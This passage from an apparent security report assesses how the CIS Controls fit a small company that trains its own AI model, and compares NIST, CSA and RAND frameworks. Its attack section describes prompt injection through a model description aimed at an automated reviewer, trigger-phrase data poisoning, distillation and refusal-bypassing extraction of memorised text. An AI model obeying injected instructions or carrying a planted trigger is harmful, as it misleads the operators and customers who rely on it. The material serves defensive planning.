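But moving up to IG2 means maintaining 130 safeguards, some of which depend on enterprise-grade technology and specialised expertise. If each safeguard took two hours a month to maintain, an invented average, the total would be 260 hours a month, or about 1.6 full-time employees working 160 hours each.

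| Set of safeguards | Number | Hours a month | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG1 | 56 | 112 | 0.7 |
| IG1 and 12 selected additions | 68 | 136 | 0.85 |
| IG2 | 130 | 260 | 1.6 |
| IG3 | 153 | 306 | 1.9 |

IG2 would take 16% of the ten people's time and still leave out role-based access (6.8) and logging access to sensitive data (3.14), which start at IG3. The company would do better to implement IG1 and add the safeguards that protect its model. Twelve sensible additions would be 2.5 (allowing only approved software, extended to models), 3.8, 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.14 (data protection), 6.8 (roles), 8.9 and 8.10 (central logs and their retention), 12.2 and 13.4 (network separation), and 16.5 (trusted components). If the company sells access to the model, it also needs a gateway (13.10).

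Control 16 has a second ranking that suits such a company better. It divides organisations into three Development Groups by how much software they build, and CIS advises any enterprise that delivers software as a service to treat the highest group as a minimum. A ten-person company that sells access to its own model would therefore be in the top group for application security.

### The 18 Controls on a machine-learning system

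The table rates each Control as a whole for a company that trains and serves its own models. Five apply as written, 11 need reinterpretation and two fit poorly.

| Control | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enterprise assets | Needs reinterpretation | Many jobs end before a daily scan, so the inventory has to use the orchestrator's records |
| 2. Software assets | Needs reinterpretation | Weights act like software, but ordinary allowlisting tools don't check them |
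| 3. Data protection | Needs reinterpretation | Encrypted storage doesn't protect weights in memory, and DLP tools rarely recognise them |
| 4. Secure configuration | Needs reinterpretation | Serving software appears to have no CIS Benchmark, and idle sessions may control running jobs |
| 5. Account management | Needs reinterpretation | Programs hold many of the accounts, some for only minutes |
| 6. Access control | Needs reinterpretation | Programs can't confirm a second factor, and defined roles start only at IG3 |
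| 7. Vulnerability management | Needs reinterpretation | Monthly patching is too slow for inference servers and interrupts long training runs |
| 8. Audit logs | Needs reinterpretation | Training records must outlast 90 days, and notebook code escapes command-line logs |
| 9. E-mail and browsers | Fits poorly | Six of its seven safeguards have almost nothing to apply to on a cluster |
| 10. Malware defences | Fits poorly | Agents can delay synchronous training and miss many of the likely attacks |
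| 11. Data recovery | Needs reinterpretation | Every backup of the weights is another copy to steal |
| 12. Network infrastructure | Applies as written | Separate zones and dedicated administrative machines suit a cluster well |
| 13. Network monitoring | Needs reinterpretation | Filtering works between zones, but inspection fails on the fast training network |
| 14. Security training | Applies as written | Researchers face the usual risks, and 14.9 leaves room for cluster topics |
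| 15. Service providers | Applies as written | Contracts and assessments suit GPU providers and model hosts |
| 16. Application security | Needs reinterpretation | Component lists must include models and datasets |
| 17. Incident response | Applies as written | The process carries over, though the plan must cover stolen weights |
| 18. Penetration testing | Applies as written | The company can choose a scope that includes the registry and checkpoints |

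## Attacks the safeguards do not address and what other control sets add

Even if a company implemented every safeguard that applies to its cluster, an outsider could still misuse its model by sending it text. Prompt injection, poisoning training data, copying a model through its answers and recovering its training data all work on fully patched systems, using access the attacker is allowed to have. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of a model's life and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on agents. It uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to use that term.

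### Prompt injection

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches it to give the operator's instructions priority, but nothing in the model enforces this. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into the user's request or, in the indirect form, into a document that the model will read later. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and customers' text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Nobody has found an equally reliable separation for language models.

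Suppose the example company uses an agent to sort the open models that engineers want to add to the registry. Someone publishes a model whose description includes instructions for automated reviewers to recommend it. The files use a safe format, their hashes match, and the agent has permission to read the description.

Safeguard 16.10 (IG2) comes closest to addressing this attack. It calls for checks on the size, type and range of inputs, but the description passes them because it is ordinary text of ordinary length. The safeguard also calls for least privilege, which helps more. If the agent can only write a recommendation and a person has to approve the model, the attacker can cause a misleading recommendation but can't make the agent approve the model. The attacker can still misuse whatever the agent is permitted to do. For example, an agent that answers customers' e-mail has to be able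 to send messages, so an attacker might get it to send the wrong file.

CIS's guidance for models goes further than the safeguard and recommends treating every model input as untrusted, cleaning retrieved text and hardening system prompts. RAND includes strict input filtering in its baseline controls. Such filters are hard to rely on. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

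If a filter stops 99% of injection attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who plants a single document and never sees the result has far fewer chances to adapt. The company should therefore use filters to reduce successful injections, and choose the agent's permissions on the assumption that some will succeed.

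### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour by publishing text that the developer will collect for training. The poisoned documents typically pair a rare phrase with an unwanted response, so the model behaves normally until the phrase appears in its input.

If a company counts datasets as components, the nearest safeguard is 16.5 (IG2), which requires third-party components to come from trusted sources. Access lists (3.3) and hashes help protect against tampering with a dataset after the company has collected it. These measures work well for fine-tuning data, which usually comes from a few known people. They are much less effective for text from the public web, because anyone can write it and the company can't vet every author.

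In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number barely changed with model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show how many documents a more harmful behaviour would take. It also doesn't show whether the number stays constant for much larger models.

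If it does, checking samples by hand is unlikely to find the poisoned documents. Suppose the example company trained its model on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, in documents of 1,000 tokens each. That makes 1.4 billion documents, and 250 poisoned ones would be one in 5.6 million. Staff who read 100,000 documents chosen at random would have a 1.8% chance of finding at least one. Software can search the whole collection for odd repeated phrases, though a careful attacker may vary the wording. Records that link each model to its dataset version let the company find the documents and retrain once somebody notices the behaviour, but they don't prevent poisoning.

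### Copying a model through its answers

The Controls contain no safeguard against distillation, in which a customer asks permitted questions and trains another model on the answers. The weekly log review in Safeguard 8.11 comes closest, since a reviewer may notice that many accounts behave alike. Anthropic detected distillation through fraudulent accounts by comparing accounts in this way, but a customer using thousands of accounts could finish before the next weekly review. The company should use software to compare accounts daily.

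RAND's baseline controls include monitoring applications for misuse, partly to reduce unauthorised extraction of models. This addresses extraction more directly than anything in Control 8, but the company still has to work out which patterns to look for. An attacker who copies a model slowly while staying within ordinary usage, or who buys other people's conversations with it, may produce no detectable pattern.

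### Recovering training data

Models memorise some of the text they train on, especially text that occurs many times. A user who supplies the beginning of a passage can sometimes get the model to continue it word for word. In a related attack, membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. A record's presence can be sensitive if the dataset contains, say, the records of one clinic's patients.

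Safeguards 3.3 and 3.5, both in IG1, come closest to addressing training-data extraction. They limit who can read the dataset and require its secure disposal. Neither covers the copy that the model's weights may contain, so someone without permission to read the dataset may still get part of it from the endpoint, even after the company has deleted it.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bypassed the refusals of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model released in 2025, and got it to reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. GPT-4.1, released the same year, reproduced only a small part of it. A famous book probably occurs many times in the training data, in whole or in quotations, so this result is weak evidence about whether a model would reproduce a customer's record that occurs once. It does show that a model's usual refusals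 are weak protection for text it has memorised.

RAND recommends differential privacy, a way of training that adds random noise to limit the influence of any one example. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. With ε = 1, adding or removing one record changes any such probability by a factor of at most 2.7. If a record occurs k times, that limit rises to e^(kε). With ten copies it is about 22,000, which is too high to give useful protection, so the company has to remove duplicates first. For the same reason, a setting that protects individual customers gives no meaningful guarantee against 250 poisoned documents. The noise also makes models less accurate, which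 is a reason to use the method for fine-tuning on customer records and not for the whole training run.

RAND's list pairs each measure with the threats it is supposed to mitigate, and these pairings should be read with some caution. For example, it lists manipulated inputs among the threats that encrypting weights and applying differential privacy mitigate, but encrypting weight files can't stop a customer from sending a hostile prompt.

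### The evidence behind the Controls' priorities

CIS bases its priorities partly on the Community Defense Model, which scores safeguards against ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. The first edition (CIS, 2020) scored Version 7.1 of the Controls. The second, published in September 2021, covers the current 153 safeguards.

CIS describes each of the five most prevalent types of attack as a set of ATT&CK techniques, called an attack pattern, and records which safeguards defend against each technique. The score is the share of techniques with a defence. CIS (2021) gives these figures for IG1:

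| Attack type | Techniques that IG1 defends against |
|---|---|
| Malware | 77% |
| Ransomware | 78% |
| Web application hacking | 86% |
| Insider privilege and misuse | 86% |
| Targeted intrusions | 83% |

Across all five attack types, IG1 defends against 77% of the techniques and the full set of safeguards defends against 91%. The 97 safeguards outside IG1 add 14 percentage points, which is CIS's main argument for starting with IG1. Across all ATT&CK techniques, the figures are 74% and 86%.

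These percentages count techniques and don't give the chance of stopping an attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, IG1 covers a random 77% of the possible techniques, and it blocks everything it covers. An attacker who knows one technique for each step succeeds 0.06% of the time (0.23⁵). An attacker who knows three for each step needs only one of the three to be uncovered, and succeeds 4.7% of the time ((1 − 0.77³)⁵), about 70 times as often. Real safeguards also block only some of what they cover. These limits probably explain why IG1 can score 83% on targeted intrusions even though CIS reserves its measures against sophisticated attackers for IG3.

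Safeguard 4.1, secure configuration, was the most effective against all five attack types. CIS points to its Benchmarks for implementing it, but there appears to be none for model-serving software, so an AI company has to write much of its own guidance.

The data are old as well. According to CIS, the second edition draws on Verizon's breach report for 2020, version 8.2 of ATT&CK and other threat reports, all from before companies widely deployed language models. In a June webinar, *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), CIS promised a third edition during 2026. It will record whether a safeguard stops an attacker and at what point in the attack. It does not appear to have come out by early December.

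MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which includes prompt injection, poisoned training data and the theft of models or data through an inference endpoint. CIS (2024) maps Version 8 to ATT&CK's enterprise catalogue, but CIS has apparently published no coverage figure for ATLAS comparable to the 86%. Many safeguards address the ordinary steps in ATLAS, such as using stolen accounts and exploiting public-facing applications, but coverage is likely to be much lower for the techniques that are unique to AI.

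The nearest equivalent, MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report*, sets out a way to assess AI systems that combines the threats in ATLAS with NIST's standards rather than the CIS Controls. A company that wants to stay with the CIS Controls can use ATLAS under Safeguard 16.14, which requires threat modelling, or examining a design for ways someone could attack it. For each ATLAS technique that could affect the registry or the endpoint, engineers would write down which safeguard applies and what it doesn't address. Safeguard 16.14 starts at IG3, but a small team can do a first version of this exercise in a few days.

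### Whether to extend the Controls or supplement them

CIS maintains that extending the Controls to AI gives organisations clear actions without making them adopt a new framework, and that this requires "no additional skillset or learning". The case for extending the Controls is strong. An organisation that already has owners, inventories and audits for 153 safeguards can add models to them more cheaply than it can build a second programme, and it still needs those safeguards because attackers still steal credentials and exploit unpatched servers. But the claim about skills is hard to accept, because staff need new ones to judge whether a filter resists prompts adapted to evade it, or to choose ε for a training run.

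CIS also recommends more than extending its existing safeguards to AI. It writes in a guide that some AI risks require explicit operational controls, such as enforcing the boundaries of what enters a model's context. These recommendations do not change the 153 numbered safeguards, so an auditor who checks only the safeguards could pass a company that has implemented none of these controls.

Ventura (2026), in *Applying CIS Controls to AI Workflows*, a paper for the SANS Institute, proposes using the CIS Controls together with AI-specific frameworks. Ventura argues that traditional frameworks need interpretation before they are effective for AI, while AI frameworks explain the new risks but assume basic security is already in place. Ventura adds that the two kinds aren't integrated or easily translated into each other. This is the main drawback of the proposal, since each company has to match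 two overlapping lists. Ventura is the lead instructor of SANS's course on the CIS Controls and so has a professional interest in keeping them central.

MITRE notes that AI gives attackers more to target because it depends on data and on learning from them. Patches and permissions don't remove that dependence, so there is a case for dedicated AI controls. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, a review from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, covers general frameworks such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and AI-specific ones such as ATLAS. It finds inadequate controls for adversarial attacks and a lack of threat intelligence about AI. But it also finds that organisations have not integrated AI risks well enough into ordinary security, which is a reason not to manage them in a separate programme.

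Ventura's position is the most convincing for a company that trains models. No safeguard stops any of the four attacks, so extending the CIS Controls without adding another framework leaves the company exposed to them. Most of the incidents on clusters and gateways, however, began with an ordinary failure such as a missing login. A business that only uses a provider's chatbot has less reason to add a second framework, and CIS's guides may be enough for it.

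### NIST's overlays and profile

NIST plans to adapt measures from its catalogue, SP 800-53, into overlays for AI, as it did for supercomputers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an AI system's security is closely tied to the infrastructure it runs on, and that many organisations already apply the catalogue. NIST was also responding to feedback "not to reinvent the wheel". It decided against one overlay for all AI because different systems and components need more specific advice.

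The project covers five cases: adapting generative models, using and fine-tuning predictive ones (which classify or forecast), single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) scheduled the volumes for 2026 to early 2027. The volume for developers best fits the example company, which trains its own model, but NIST began with predictive models and published an annotated outline for them in January. In May, an official expected a draft that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). On 20 October, the project's renamed page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only a concept paper and the outline, so the company can't yet build on these overlays.

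The Cyber AI Profile is broader and less detailed. It applies the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to both the security of AI systems and the use of AI in cyber defence. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025, and comments closed at the end of January. NIST now calls it the Cyber SI Profile and lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". A profile can help managers find subjects they have overlooked, but an engineer configuring a registry needs the detail of an overlay.

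### The AI Controls Matrix and RAND's security levels

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a finished set of AI-specific controls in 18 domains. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how companies that develop and train models should apply each control, with separate guidance for other kinds of provider.

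The matrix requires more proof than the CIS Controls do, including an independent assessment at least once a year, with adversarial testing where applicable. It also calls for providers to keep evidence that connects model versions, training data and deployed systems. The example company would then have to show an outsider that it can trace a deployed model to its source, which Control 8 doesn't require. But much of the audit guidance concerns policies, responsibilities and reports, and a ten-person company could spend a long time on those before it protected its weights any better.

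RAND takes the opposite approach and starts with the attacker. Besides the baseline controls, its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, each by the attackers that a company at that level could probably keep from stealing its weights:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
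| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

The report recommends keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, hardening the interfaces to the weights, running an insider-threat programme and using confidential computing. Several of these measures also appear in the CIS Controls in a general form, but the levels add a way to decide how far to take them. A small company can't use CIS's Implementation Groups to decide whether its model needs protection against a rival's hired hackers or a foreign intelligence service.

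| Set | Training cluster | Registry | Inference endpoint | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays | A planned volume for AI developers | Measures for training data, weights and settings | Planned volumes for generative models and agents | To follow from a sample risk assessment |
| Cyber AI Profile | Outcomes for managers to aim at | The same outcomes | The same outcomes, plus AI used in defence | None in particular |
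| AI Controls Matrix | Yearly independent assessment of model development | Evidence linking data, model and deployment | Adversarial testing where applicable | Each provider's own risk assessment decides |
| RAND's levels | Fewer people and systems with access to weights | Fewer copies of the weights | Interfaces hardened against weight theft | Five tiers, from amateurs to states |

The example company might aim for RAND's level 3, since the most likely thieves of a commercial 70-billion-parameter model are criminals, insiders and competitors. It would then look more closely at administrators who can read weights from memory, a risk its permission table does little to limit. RAND's levels don't help much against prompt injection or poisoned data, because neither requires stealing the weights. To cover those attacks, the company can take tests from the AI Controls Matrix and threats from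 ATLAS, and add both to the yearly penetration test that Control 18 already requires.
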